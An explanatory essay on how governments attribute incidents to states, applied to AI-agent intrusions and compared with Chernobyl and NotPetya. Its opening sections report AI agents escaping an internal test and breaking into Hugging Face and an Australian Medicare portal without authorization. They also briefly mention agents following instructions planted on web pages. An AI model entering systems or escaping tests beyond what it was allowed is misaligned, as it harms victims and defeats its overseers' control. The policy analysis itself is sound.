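# Accident or rival's fault: how blaming a state shapes the response to AI incidents

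## What it means to attribute an incident to a state

Attribution means finding out who is responsible for a harmful act and, if a foreign government may have been involved, deciding whether to hold that government to account. States have done this mostly for cyberattacks. In 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into several computer systems that nobody had told them to enter, and governments now face the same task with AI incidents. Their conclusions may greatly affect the response. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 led to treaties, while the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 led to sanctions.

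Suppose an AI agent gets into the networks of nine hospitals in country A and disables the computers that handle admissions, scans and prescriptions. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances take patients to other towns. The logs contain thousands of commands, sent far faster than a person could type, from rented servers in three foreign countries, including A's longtime rival, B. For a week, nobody knows whose agent it was.

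The target is a likely one, since hackers, increasingly with the help of AI, attack health care more than any other sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. The week of ignorance also has a precedent. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. In its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an intrusion by an autonomous agent and admitted that it did not know which model had powered the agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own and had escaped from an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

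The victim could not see this for itself because the evidence in such cases is split, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains. The victim sees the traffic and the damage. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to a customer's account, but it cannot quickly tell which of its many sessions did the damage. In July the answer emerged only when two separate investigations came together.

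### Four questions about one night

A's government has to find out what caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, whether anyone was negligent, and which state, if any, is responsible for it.

Investigators may establish within days that an agent found a flaw in software that all nine hospitals use and shut the machines down. That finding is consistent with almost any motive. Chocron and colleagues classify an incident by the aim of whoever deployed the agent, regardless of the size of the damage. The harm is intentional if that person set the agent on its target. It is unintentional if they wanted something else and the agent misread its goal, pursued it too hard, ran with the wrong settings or obeyed an instruction planted on a web page. In that last case somebody did mean harm, but not the person who deployed the agent.

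Someone who meant no harm may still have been careless, and psychologists have studied how people judge this. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work for a test of language models. A person can cause harm without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without deserving blame. Carelessness depends on whether the person knew or should have foreseen the outcome, whether they could have prevented it, and whether they had a duty to. In one of the paper's scenarios, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building anyway, and the soldier next in the chain knows too. All three helped cause the injuries, but they differ in what they knew and in how free they were to act otherwise. A company's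 managers, its engineers and the person who typed the agent's instructions can differ in much the same ways.

This psychology is about individuals and doesn't address the state's role. Even if A's government knew everything about the agent, its owner and the owner's motives, it would still have to decide whether B's government supported them, should have stopped them, or had no involvement in the incident.

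### Technical, political and legal attribution

Technical attribution means finding out which system, person or group caused an incident. How far the search has to go depends on who needs the answer. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes tracing an attack to a machine, to the human who launched it, and to the adversary ultimately responsible. A hospital's engineers only need to identify the machine so they can cut it off, while a prosecutor needs to identify the person who launched the attack.

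Political attribution is a government's decision to hold a state responsible, whether it says so publicly or privately. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, uses the term for "public or strategic declarations". A Government of Canada framework includes informing the responsible state, the broader public or both. The broader sense is more useful here because a private accusation can start a dispute just as a public one can. An essay for the Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes sense-making (establishing what happened) from meaning-making (influencing how others interpret it), and public attribution is a form of meaning-making.

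Legal attribution means treating conduct as a state's own under the international law of state responsibility. It depends largely on whether the people who acted belonged to the state or followed its instructions, and it has consequences that an accusation does not. Chen and colleagues stress that political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. They add that AI makes legal attribution harder, because a system that runs with little human intervention obscures the human agency that lawyers look for.

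Any of the three can occur alone. Technical attribution did so after 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI's security team had documented the episode by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told the Australian government on 10 September that its agent was responsible, which settled the technical question. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. No one suggested that the US government had ordered the intrusion, and Australia did not accuse the United States.

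A political attribution can also be made before the facts support it. A's president could name B on television on the third day, based on one rented server and a bad history. Kastelic (2022), in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists hasty or biased political decisions among the causes of misattribution, along with the assumption that a state is automatically responsible for whatever originates on its territory. Outsiders may have trouble telling a rash accusation from a sound one. Canada holds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution, according to the collection of national statements kept by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* argues that international law should require enough evidence for others to check the claim.

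Legal attribution is the least natural of the three to occur on its own, but it can. If a government acknowledges an act and adopts it as its own, lawyers can treat the act as the state's, even if no investigator identified the system that did the damage and the injured government would rather not pursue the matter.

### Faults, rivals and the hard case

In relations between states, a no-fault incident is one for which nobody blames an adversary, though somebody may well have made a mistake. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the main US anti-hacking statute covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to have a highly capable model exploit software flaws with its safeguards deliberately turned off, although no court has yet ruled on how the statute applies to such models. Australia's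 deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the Medicare breach was unintended but "fundamentally unacceptable", and Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The breach would remain a no-fault incident even if the company ended up in court.

A rival-implicating incident is one that the harmed state's government or public connects with a rival state, whether by intent, negligence or mere origin. "Accident" and "rival-implicating incident" both describe how people in the harmed country see the event, so the label can change while the facts stay the same. People in state A might see an incident at its hospitals as a domestic emergency at first, then as a grievance against state B two days later, after a newspaper publishes a map of the servers involved. The labels can also overlap, because a government may know that an agent came from its rival and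 still not blame the rival.

Crossing the origin of the harm with its cause gives nine cases.

| Origin | Accident | Negligence | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | Invented: a hospital's own agent, carefully tested, hits a fault nobody could have foreseen and locks the staff out | Invented: a contractor gives an agent far more access than it needs, and it wipes patient records | Invented: a dismissed employee sets an agent on the hospital's files |
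| Rival | Invented: a company in B tests an agent behind sound barriers; it gets out and disables A's hospitals | Real: Chernobyl, 1986, as seen from Western Europe | Real: NotPetya, 2017, as seen from Kyiv or Washington |
| Unknown | Invented: an untraced agent misreads an ambiguous instruction and floods an emergency line with calls | Invented, from Chocron and colleagues: a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms a service that cannot tell whose it is | Real: the July 2026 intrusion as Hugging Face first described it |

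Incidents move between these cells as facts come in. The July intrusion changed cells after five days, when OpenAI came forward and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". Accidents are also hard to separate from negligence. Most people call Chernobyl an accident, even though design flaws and operators' mistakes both contributed to it. The Medicare case shows that allies need a separate row.

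The hard case is an accident that originates in the rival state. Suppose that on the eighth day a software company in B writes to A's health ministry, saying that its agent was collecting prices for medical equipment and that nobody told it to enter a hospital's systems. This may be true, but B's intelligence service would want the company to send the same letter if it were false.

In *Hostile acts without intent*, a Lowy Institute comment on the Medicare breach, former White House staffer Cory Alpert wrote that if OpenAI were swapped for a Russian or Chinese entity, Australia would "rightfully assume" that an adversary had made a deliberate political choice. This prediction is plausible, though untested. It is more doubtful that Australia would be right to assume this. Some extra suspicion of a rival is reasonable, since rivals attack more often than allies, but how much should remain depends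 on the evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40 in 100 intrusions from B's companies are deliberate, against 1 in 100 from an ally's, and that the logs show the agent wandering about in a way that is ten times likelier in an accident than in an attack. The odds of an attack by B fall from 40:60 to 4:60, or a probability of about 6%. For the ally, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If B is good at faking accidents, so that the wandering is only twice as likely in a real one, the probability for B is 25%. A therefore has grounds to keep suspecting B long after it would have cleared an ally, but none of these probabilities would justify assuming an attack.

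That calculation requires logs, and working through them takes time. Australia had weeks to investigate the Medicare breach. In a more acute crisis, Alpert warns, leaders may have only minutes, which raises the risk that they mistake an accident for an attack.

### Developer, modifier, operator

"B's agent" is also ambiguous, because B may be linked to the agent's developer, modifier or operator. The developer trained the model, the modifier later altered it, and the operator was running it when the harm occurred. These may be one company or three unrelated parties in three countries. Chocron and colleagues cite an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets in which the operator was a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, and the developer was the American company Anthropic.

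*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction for cyber operations that an AI initiates. It separates the questions of which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and stresses that answering one does not answer the others. It also cites the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations, for the view that even the fact that an operation originated from a government's own infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state. A rented server in B is much weaker evidence than the use of government infrastructure.

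Different parties can most easily hold these roles when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Someone who runs a copy on their own machines needs no account with the developer, so the developer has no record of what the copy does. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose relies on such records, so it does not work in these cases. If the agent in A's hospitals had used a model trained in B, altered by a hobbyist in a third country and run by a criminal in A itself, a headline about B's AI would have been accurate about the developer but badly misleading about who caused the incident.

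### Whether blame does anything

Suppose A recalls its ambassador from B. It may have done so because it blamed B for the hospital incident. Or relations may already have been so bad that A would have blamed B regardless, and was looking for a reason to recall the ambassador anyway.

Some research on public attribution is consistent with the second reading. The think tank interface observes that states typically attribute operations to their adversaries. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2023) argue that a government deciding whether to accuse another state needs to understand the geopolitical setting and its allies' position as well as the operation itself. If accusations mostly follow old enmities, then sanctions after an attack and treaties after an accident may reflect which states were already friendly. However, Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the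 gap between how China and the United States understand public attribution was itself increasingly damaging relations. This is the judgement of close observers, not a measurement, but it suggests that accusing a state has effects of its own. Chernobyl also fits poorly with the simpler version of the second reading, because the reactor belonged to the West's chief rival and treaties still followed.

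Blaming another state for an incident may change what states do, or it may only reflect the relations they already had. A clean test would compare incidents that did similar harm between states with similar relations, and that differed only in whether the victim blamed the other side. There are few such incidents in history.

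## Chernobyl and NotPetya compared

Chernobyl and NotPetya fall well short of that test. Western governments blamed Moscow in both cases, but they blamed it for different things, asked different things of it and got different responses.

### Chernobyl, April to September 1986

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine began a test of how long the fourth reactor could keep producing electricity after a power cut. *The Chernobyl Accident* (Malone, 1987) reconstructs the night from press reports and the later Soviet account. The crew had lowered the reactor's power, turned off its emergency cooling and withdrawn all but a few of the control rods, which restrain the nuclear reaction. Heat and steam built up within seconds. Less than forty seconds into the test, the shift manager attempted an emergency shutdown, but this could not prevent two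 explosions, which blew the roof off. The reactor had no containment structure, so the graphite in its core burned in the open air for at least a week.

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. On Monday 28 April, a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant walked past a radiation detector and set off the alarm. The Swedes checked their own plant, then found unusually high readings at monitoring stations throughout the country. The Soviet government announced the accident only that evening, in a statement a few sentences long, and added little for days afterwards. On 5 May, shifting winds brought the fallout into central Europe.

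The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued a statement from their summit in Tokyo on the same day, nine days after the explosion. They said that any country with nuclear power owed others prompt and complete information about accidents, and that the Soviet Union had failed to provide it. In the same statement, they called for a treaty committing its parties to report nuclear accidents.

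Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, replied on television on 14 May. He accused Western politicians and media of exploiting the accident for an anti-Soviet campaign, then proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, much like the one they had proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated to its members a Soviet document quoting a more contrite part of the speech, on the lessons of Chernobyl for the safety of technology and for "discipline, order and organization". The document also used the accident to argue against war, because of what would happen if someone bombed a reactor.

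The agency's board decided on 21 May to hold a review meeting, which took place in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). At the meeting, Soviet experts presented their account, then worked with the agency's safety advisers on an agreed report. A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

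### What the conventions require

The negotiators needed only four months, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) calls unprecedented. They could build on earlier work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States had proposed a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. The prevailing view was that a binding text would take too long and advisory rules should come first, so the IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Chernobyl made governments willing to turn that material into treaties.

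The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident under a state's jurisdiction or control releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety. The state must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, of the accident's nature, time and place. It must then share what it knows about the release, the weather, the protective measures it is taking and the cause. The cause may be "assumed or established", so a government can't wait for a finished investigation before it reports. The convention covers reactors, fuel and waste facilities, the transport of nuclear material, and radioactive power sources in spacecraft.

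The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is weaker. A country that needs help can choose whether to ask for it. Any country it asks must promptly say whether it can help, but does not have to do so.

Neither text sets a safety standard for reactors, penalises late notice or creates a right to compensation, which later liability treaties took up. The notification convention doesn't define how much radiation counts as significant for another country, so the first judgement falls to the government with the most reason to play the accident down. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. A binding convention on the safety of power plants followed only in 1994.

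These gaps probably helped the conventions take effect quickly. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. The notification convention created a duty to inform neighbouring countries, which was much of what the G7 had asked for in May. The Soviet Union could accept that duty for the future without conceding that it had broken one in April.

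### Why no government brought a claim

The harmed countries made no formal claims, but they did not regard Chernobyl as bad luck. Malone lists the threats that appeared in news reports between May and July 1986. The European Parliament called on Moscow to compensate Western European farmers, and the West German government, which had to pay its own farmers under domestic law, demanded that Moscow cover the cost. The US state of Oregon announced a bill of $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in an Italian court for $730.

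No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl before an international tribunal, more because there was no obvious place to bring one than because of forgiveness. Legal experts pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* that the Soviet Union had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the World Court. It also belonged to no treaty that obliged it to pay for reactor accidents. The experts thought Moscow might still pay something to improve its image, but it never did. Malone considered the Soviet Union certainly responsible under international law and noted that it had acknowledged negligence, but judged recovery uncertain and enforcement virtually impossible.

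Britain's agriculture minister said that London was considering a claim over Chernobyl but hesitated because the precedent could have let Scandinavian countries claim against Britain for acid rain. Swedish officials studied a lawsuit and concluded that they probably could not bring one. So a government may blame another state but decline to pursue a claim because its legal options are poor or because the same rule would apply to itself.

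### From operator error to reactor design

The August meeting produced the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1 after the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. The report relied on what the Soviet delegation had disclosed and attributed the accident mainly to the operators, who had broken procedures and disabled safety systems. A Soviet court later sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, to ten years in prison, and he served three.

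In 1991 a commission of the Soviet nuclear safety regulator re-examined the causes, and its findings led the IAEA to revise its report as *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). The revision gave much more weight to two features of the reactor. At low power, the reaction tended to speed up as the cooling water turned to steam. And because of the control rods' graphite sections, inserting the rods from their highest position could briefly increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. The operators did not know that pressing the emergency stop could therefore make things worse. Some actions that INSAG-1 had treated as violations turned out not to have broken any rule in force at the time.

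How far the official view moved is disputed. According to the IAEA, the advisory group stands by its general conclusions of 1986, so INSAG-7 was a large change of emphasis but did not clear the crew of blame. Dyatlov thought it did not go far enough. He complained in Nuclear Engineering International that one assumption about the flow and temperature of the coolant was still wrong, years after he had pointed this out in a 1987 letter to the agency's director general. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but he may still have been right about the coolant.

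The new emphasis shifted blame within the Soviet state, which employed the reactor's designers, builders, operators and inspectors. A participant in the reappraisal told Nuclear Engineering International that the design institute's "absolute immunity from external oversight" had made it arrogant. According to a chronology by the Dutch anti-nuclear group Laka (2011), the KGB, the Soviet security service, had reports in 1979 of construction defects at the plant's first two units. A different unit exploded, so the reports are better evidence of carelessness at the site than of the accident's cause.

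Chernobyl was therefore an accident that happened in a rival state and involved plenty of fault, and governments were partly wrong about whose fault it was when they wrote the two conventions. The error hardly affected the conventions, because the duty to warn neighbours is the same whether a crew or a designer made the mistake. But it mattered a lot for other reactors of the same type, whose operators needed to know about the control rods.

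### NotPetya, from software update to accusation

NotPetya was malware that destroyed data while disguised as ransomware. The fullest public account of how it reached one victim comes from *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a case in the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, over insurance for the losses of Merck, an American drug company. Companies doing business in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. Before 14 April 2017, intruders broke into the developer's update system and added a backdoor to the program. A Merck server in Ukraine that checked for updates automatically then installed the altered version.

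On 27 June the attackers used that access to release NotPetya, which spread from machine to machine with the help of a leaked American hacking tool. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. It scrambled files and displayed a demand for money. Victims paid thousands of dollars within hours, but most had no way to get their files back.

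NotPetya reached at least 64 countries. Ukraine suffered most. Cash machines in Kyiv stopped working, and staff at the Chernobyl site had to monitor radiation by hand, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents*. The malware also hit Russia, including its largest oil producer, Rosneft. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites, lost its most important computer systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

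The damage figures for NotPetya need some care. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) gives a loss of $300 million for the shipping company Maersk and reports, from the security firm ESET, that 80% of the damage occurred in Ukraine. PortSwigger gives the same 80% as a share of infections, which is more likely what ESET meant, since an antivirus company can count infected machines much more easily than financial losses. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). US prosecutors later put the combined losses of three victims, including a large American drug manufacturer, at nearly $1 billion. If that manufacturer is Merck, its claim alone exceeds the prosecutors' total for all three. Insurance claims and indictments may count different losses,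 so both figures could be right, but they can't be added together. CyberScoop repeats a worldwide figure of as much as $10 billion, an estimate that gives only the order of magnitude.

Ukraine's security service soon accused Russia's special services, and security companies found technical links to the group that had earlier attacked the Ukrainian power grid. Russia denied the accusation. More than seven months passed before the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance jointly made the same accusation, according to Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (2020).

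Britain went first, on 15 February 2018. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* shows the step from technical to political attribution unusually clearly. The country's cyber security agency assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The government then judged, based on that assessment and "the broader context", that the Kremlin was responsible. The second judgement extends responsibility from the people who carried out the attack to the leadership above them. The Foreign Office did not publish the evidence for either judgement.

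The White House followed within hours. It promised "international consequences", but when asked what these would be, an official said "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The Australian Government (2018) joined on 16 February, citing its own intelligence agencies and consultations with Washington and London. Russia's embassy in London replied that the charge was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

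According to Egloff, governments took the joint approach because they knew they had a problem of trust. After the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, US officials released some evidence against North Korea, and sceptics promptly found other explanations for it. By 2018 governments preferred to make accusations together to give them more weight. But the five allies share intelligence, so their five accusations may rest on much less than five independent investigations, and outsiders can't easily tell.

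### Sanctions and indictments

The American sanctions came on 15 March 2018, four weeks after the accusation, but they are hard to attribute mainly to NotPetya. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, leads with election interference. Of the five organisations and 19 people sanctioned, three organisations and 13 people were listed in connection with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian firm that had posed as American voters online.

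The remaining two organisations were Russian intelligence services, the FSB and the GRU. The Treasury held the GRU, the military service, directly responsible for NotPetya. But the United States had already sanctioned both services and four of the six listed GRU officials in December 2016, so for this group the new sanctions added only two names and another legal basis. The Treasury also mentioned the occupation of Crimea and the nerve agent attack in England eleven days earlier. The United States might have announced much the same package in March 2018 even if NotPetya had never happened.

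The European Union took longer and was more specific. Its member governments condemned NotPetya in April 2018 and created a sanctions regime for cyberattacks in May 2019. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks threatening the Union* (2019) directs the sanctions at attacks that are "wilfully carried out", so an accident would presumably fall outside it. Putting someone on the sanctions list does not attribute responsibility to a state, which each member government decides for itself.

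On 30 July 2020, three years after NotPetya, the EU used the sanctions regime for the first time. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) lists six people and three organisations over several attacks. Only one of them, a GRU centre also known as unit 74455, is listed for NotPetya. The EU thus froze the assets of part of the Russian armed forces without formally deciding whether Russia was responsible for the attack.

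In October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the same unit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), and prosecutors accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely. But the indictment put names and individual tasks on the public record, which the statements of February 2018 had not.

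### Merck and the war exclusion

Blaming Russia also gave Merck's insurers a reason not to pay. The company had 26 "all risks" property policies, worth up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Such policies cover any damage they do not expressly exclude, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Merck's excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers read "hostile" to include any government action meant to do harm. On that reading, they would owe Merck the money if criminals had written NotPetya but not if the GRU had, even though the damage was the same.

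Merck reported its losses in July 2017, and at first the insurers only reserved their rights. They expressly raised the exclusion in March 2018, the month after the British and American accusations. The accusations may have prompted this, but the court did not explain the timing. In August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay. They relied on the consultancy Kroll, which had concluded with high confidence that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the attack.

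Many insurers had settled by the time of the appeal, but eight were still contesting $699 million, just under 40% of the coverage. They lost at trial in December 2021 and on appeal in May 2023. Neither court decided who had written NotPetya. The Appellate Division held that the exclusion required some connection to military action, and that an attack on a civilian accounting program had none, whether or not a government was behind it. Courts in older cases had applied similar tests. One let an insurer refuse a claim for a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare drifted onto it, because the flare was part of combat operations.

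Attribution nearly shifted several hundred million dollars from one set of companies to another, but the wording of a clause prevented it. The remaining parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court ruled. Insurers have been changing the wording of such clauses. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from their cyber policies, and to agree with customers on how to attribute an attack to a state. Under such a policy, a government's accusation may well decide whether a hospital or a factory gets paid.

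### What differed besides blame

| | Chernobyl | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | None, but serious negligence | Deliberate attack on Ukraine, reckless spread elsewhere |
| Who suffered | Soviet citizens above all, then farmers across Europe | Ukraine above all, then companies and hospitals abroad |
| Relations with Moscow | Cold War, starting to thaw | Hostile since 2014, with sanctions in place |
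| Institutions | The IAEA, with guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Sanctions powers, but no equivalent of the IAEA |
| Moscow's conduct | Silence, then admission and a joint review | Denial |

People usually distinguish the two cases by intent, and the difference is real. Nobody at Chernobyl wanted the reactor to explode. But the harm from NotPetya was less clearly intended than the word "attack" suggests. The Foreign Office described the main targets as Ukrainian and blamed the "indiscriminate design" for the spread to other countries, including Russia. If that is right, the attackers may never have aimed at Merck, Maersk or the Pennsylvania hospitals. For these victims, NotPetya was closer to recklessness, a word the British statement also used. Western governments were responding partly to an attack on Ukraine and partly to an accident that the attackers had made very likely.

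Moscow's interests differed in the two cases because the harm was distributed differently. Soviet authorities evacuated 84,000 people from around the plant in the first weeks. Two workers died in the explosion and 28 more people died of radiation sickness soon afterwards, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry summary. Projections of eventual cancer deaths run into the thousands and remain contested. The Soviet Union therefore had its own reasons to want foreign expertise and to restore confidence in nuclear power, and Western governments with reactors also wanted to restore that confidence. Russia's losses from NotPetya were a side effect of an operation against a country it was already fighting, and a treaty against such operations would have deprived it of a weapon.

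Relations between the two sides also differed. In 1986 the superpowers were still enemies, but Gorbachev and the US president, Ronald Reagan, had met in Geneva the previous November and would meet again in Reykjavik two weeks after the special session in Vienna. In early 2018 Russia was occupying Crimea and supporting a war in eastern Ukraine, and the Treasury had already sanctioned more than 100 people and organisations over that conflict. Governments that wanted to work with Moscow in 1986 therefore had some encouragement, while those that wanted to punish it in 2018 had several reasons to do so.

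Existing institutions may explain more of the difference between the two responses than is usually recognized. In both cases governments used the tools they already had. After Chernobyl they could work through the IAEA, which had the Soviet Union as a member, a board that could call a meeting within a month, and two sets of guidelines that negotiators could build on. In 2017 the tools were sanctions. The United States had created its legal power to sanction hackers in 2015, and EU governments had agreed on their "cyber diplomacy toolbox", which includes sanctions, on 19 June 2017, eight days before NotPetya struck. A UN group of experts that was meant to develop rules for state conduct in cyberspace had broken up without agreement that same month. If an agency for cyber incidents had existed, with Russia on its board, the response might have included at least some cooperation, though it is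 hard to imagine Russia sending experts to explain what its officers had done.

The last difference is Moscow's conduct, which follows partly from the first difference. A government can admit to an accident, blame the crew and still look fairly responsible, but one that has secretly attacked its neighbour will usually deny everything, because admitting its role would mean confessing to an attack. The Soviet Union behaved badly for more than two weeks after Chernobyl but later sent its experts to Vienna. Their account spared the reactor's designers, but it gave other governments information they could use. Russia offered no such account of NotPetya in 2018, and its accusers had not asked for one. The British statement called on Russia to be a responsible member of the international community, but it named nothing for Russia to sign, disclose or repair.

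There are only two cases, and they differ in at least five ways, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast is due to blame. Chernobyl does show that governments can still agree on a treaty after publicly blaming a rival for serious harm.

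## Does blaming a rival prevent cooperation? The argument and its counterexamples

Although blaming a rival did not prevent treaties after Chernobyl, it might still make agreement less likely. People who believe this tend to leave the steps unstated, but the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments and publics respond to who caused the harm and whether they meant it, as well as to the damage.
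2. Once a government has blamed a rival, any concession to that rival looks like weakness, or like a reward for the harm.
3. Measures against a rival and measures taken with it get in each other's way.
4. An accident shows each side that it could be next, so both have a reason to agree on precautions.

So agreements are more likely after incidents that are no one's fault, and punishment is more likely after incidents that implicate a rival. Because this conclusion is about likelihood, no single counterexample can refute it, but counterexamples can show which steps in the argument are weak.

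### The theory behind the premises

Most legal systems punish murder more severely than careless driving, and intent probably matters between states too, but governments can't see each other's intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and to assume that actions that hurt them were meant to. They also see other governments as more centralised and disciplined than they are, and so mistake a subordinate's blunder for policy. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa kept provoking each other, and both governments tended to assume that the other side's men were following orders. A government that finds an AI agent from a rival country's company in its hospitals could easily make the same mistake. Jervis thought such suspicion was sometimes reasonable, since mistaking an enemy for a friend may do more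 harm than an unnecessary quarrel.

The premise about weakness comes from deterrence theory, which holds that if A lets B off, B will expect A to give way next time too. Mercer's 1996 book *Reputation and international politics* tested this against social psychology in crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation isn't worth fighting for. Mercer argues that people explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character and conduct they like by its circumstances. A rival's retreat is welcome, so they attribute it to circumstances and don't count on another. On this theory, A can concede something without B concluding that A is weak. But the same habit means that B gets little credit for behaving well, for example by sending experts to explain an accident.

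Other scholars have disputed Mercer's conclusion, and some have found conditions in which reputations matter. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) used survey experiments and text analysis, and found evidence that the public cares about reputation, though hawks and doves worry about different kinds. A leader may therefore avoid a concession because of critics at home, even if the rival would draw no lesson from it.

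The case for premise 3 is mostly practical. A joint investigation needs the suspect state's logs, samples and engineers. If the accuser is also preparing sanctions or a lawsuit, whatever the suspect hands over may become evidence against it. Sanctions can also cut off the contacts that an investigation needs. But governments often keep a dispute separate from a negotiation, as the United States and China did when they reached a cyber agreement in 2015.

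Premise 4 generalises from Chernobyl, after which every country with reactors could imagine having an accident of its own. The premise requires that the two sides face a similar risk, but it doesn't strictly require that neither blames the other, because a government can be furious about one incident and still fear the next.

### The hotline and flight 007

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. This was clearly not an accident, and President Kennedy accused Moscow on television of deliberate deception. Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which created the hotline. Each government took responsibility for the line on its own territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader.

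Drafts of such a system had existed since 1954, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, and the missile crisis finally led the two governments to set one up. One of Khrushchev's letters had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in a form he could read. A history published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, records that Washington wanted to reserve the line for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". Although the missiles had been deployed deliberately, the hotline was meant to prevent a war that neither side intended. The two governments blamed each other, yet both acted on the reasoning in premise 4.

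The Cuban missile crisis also shows that a leader who fears looking weak can make a concession in secret. Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and his administration hid the promise from the public. The hotline between Washington and Moscow needed no such secrecy, because each side gave and received the same thing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which restricted them far more than the hotline did.

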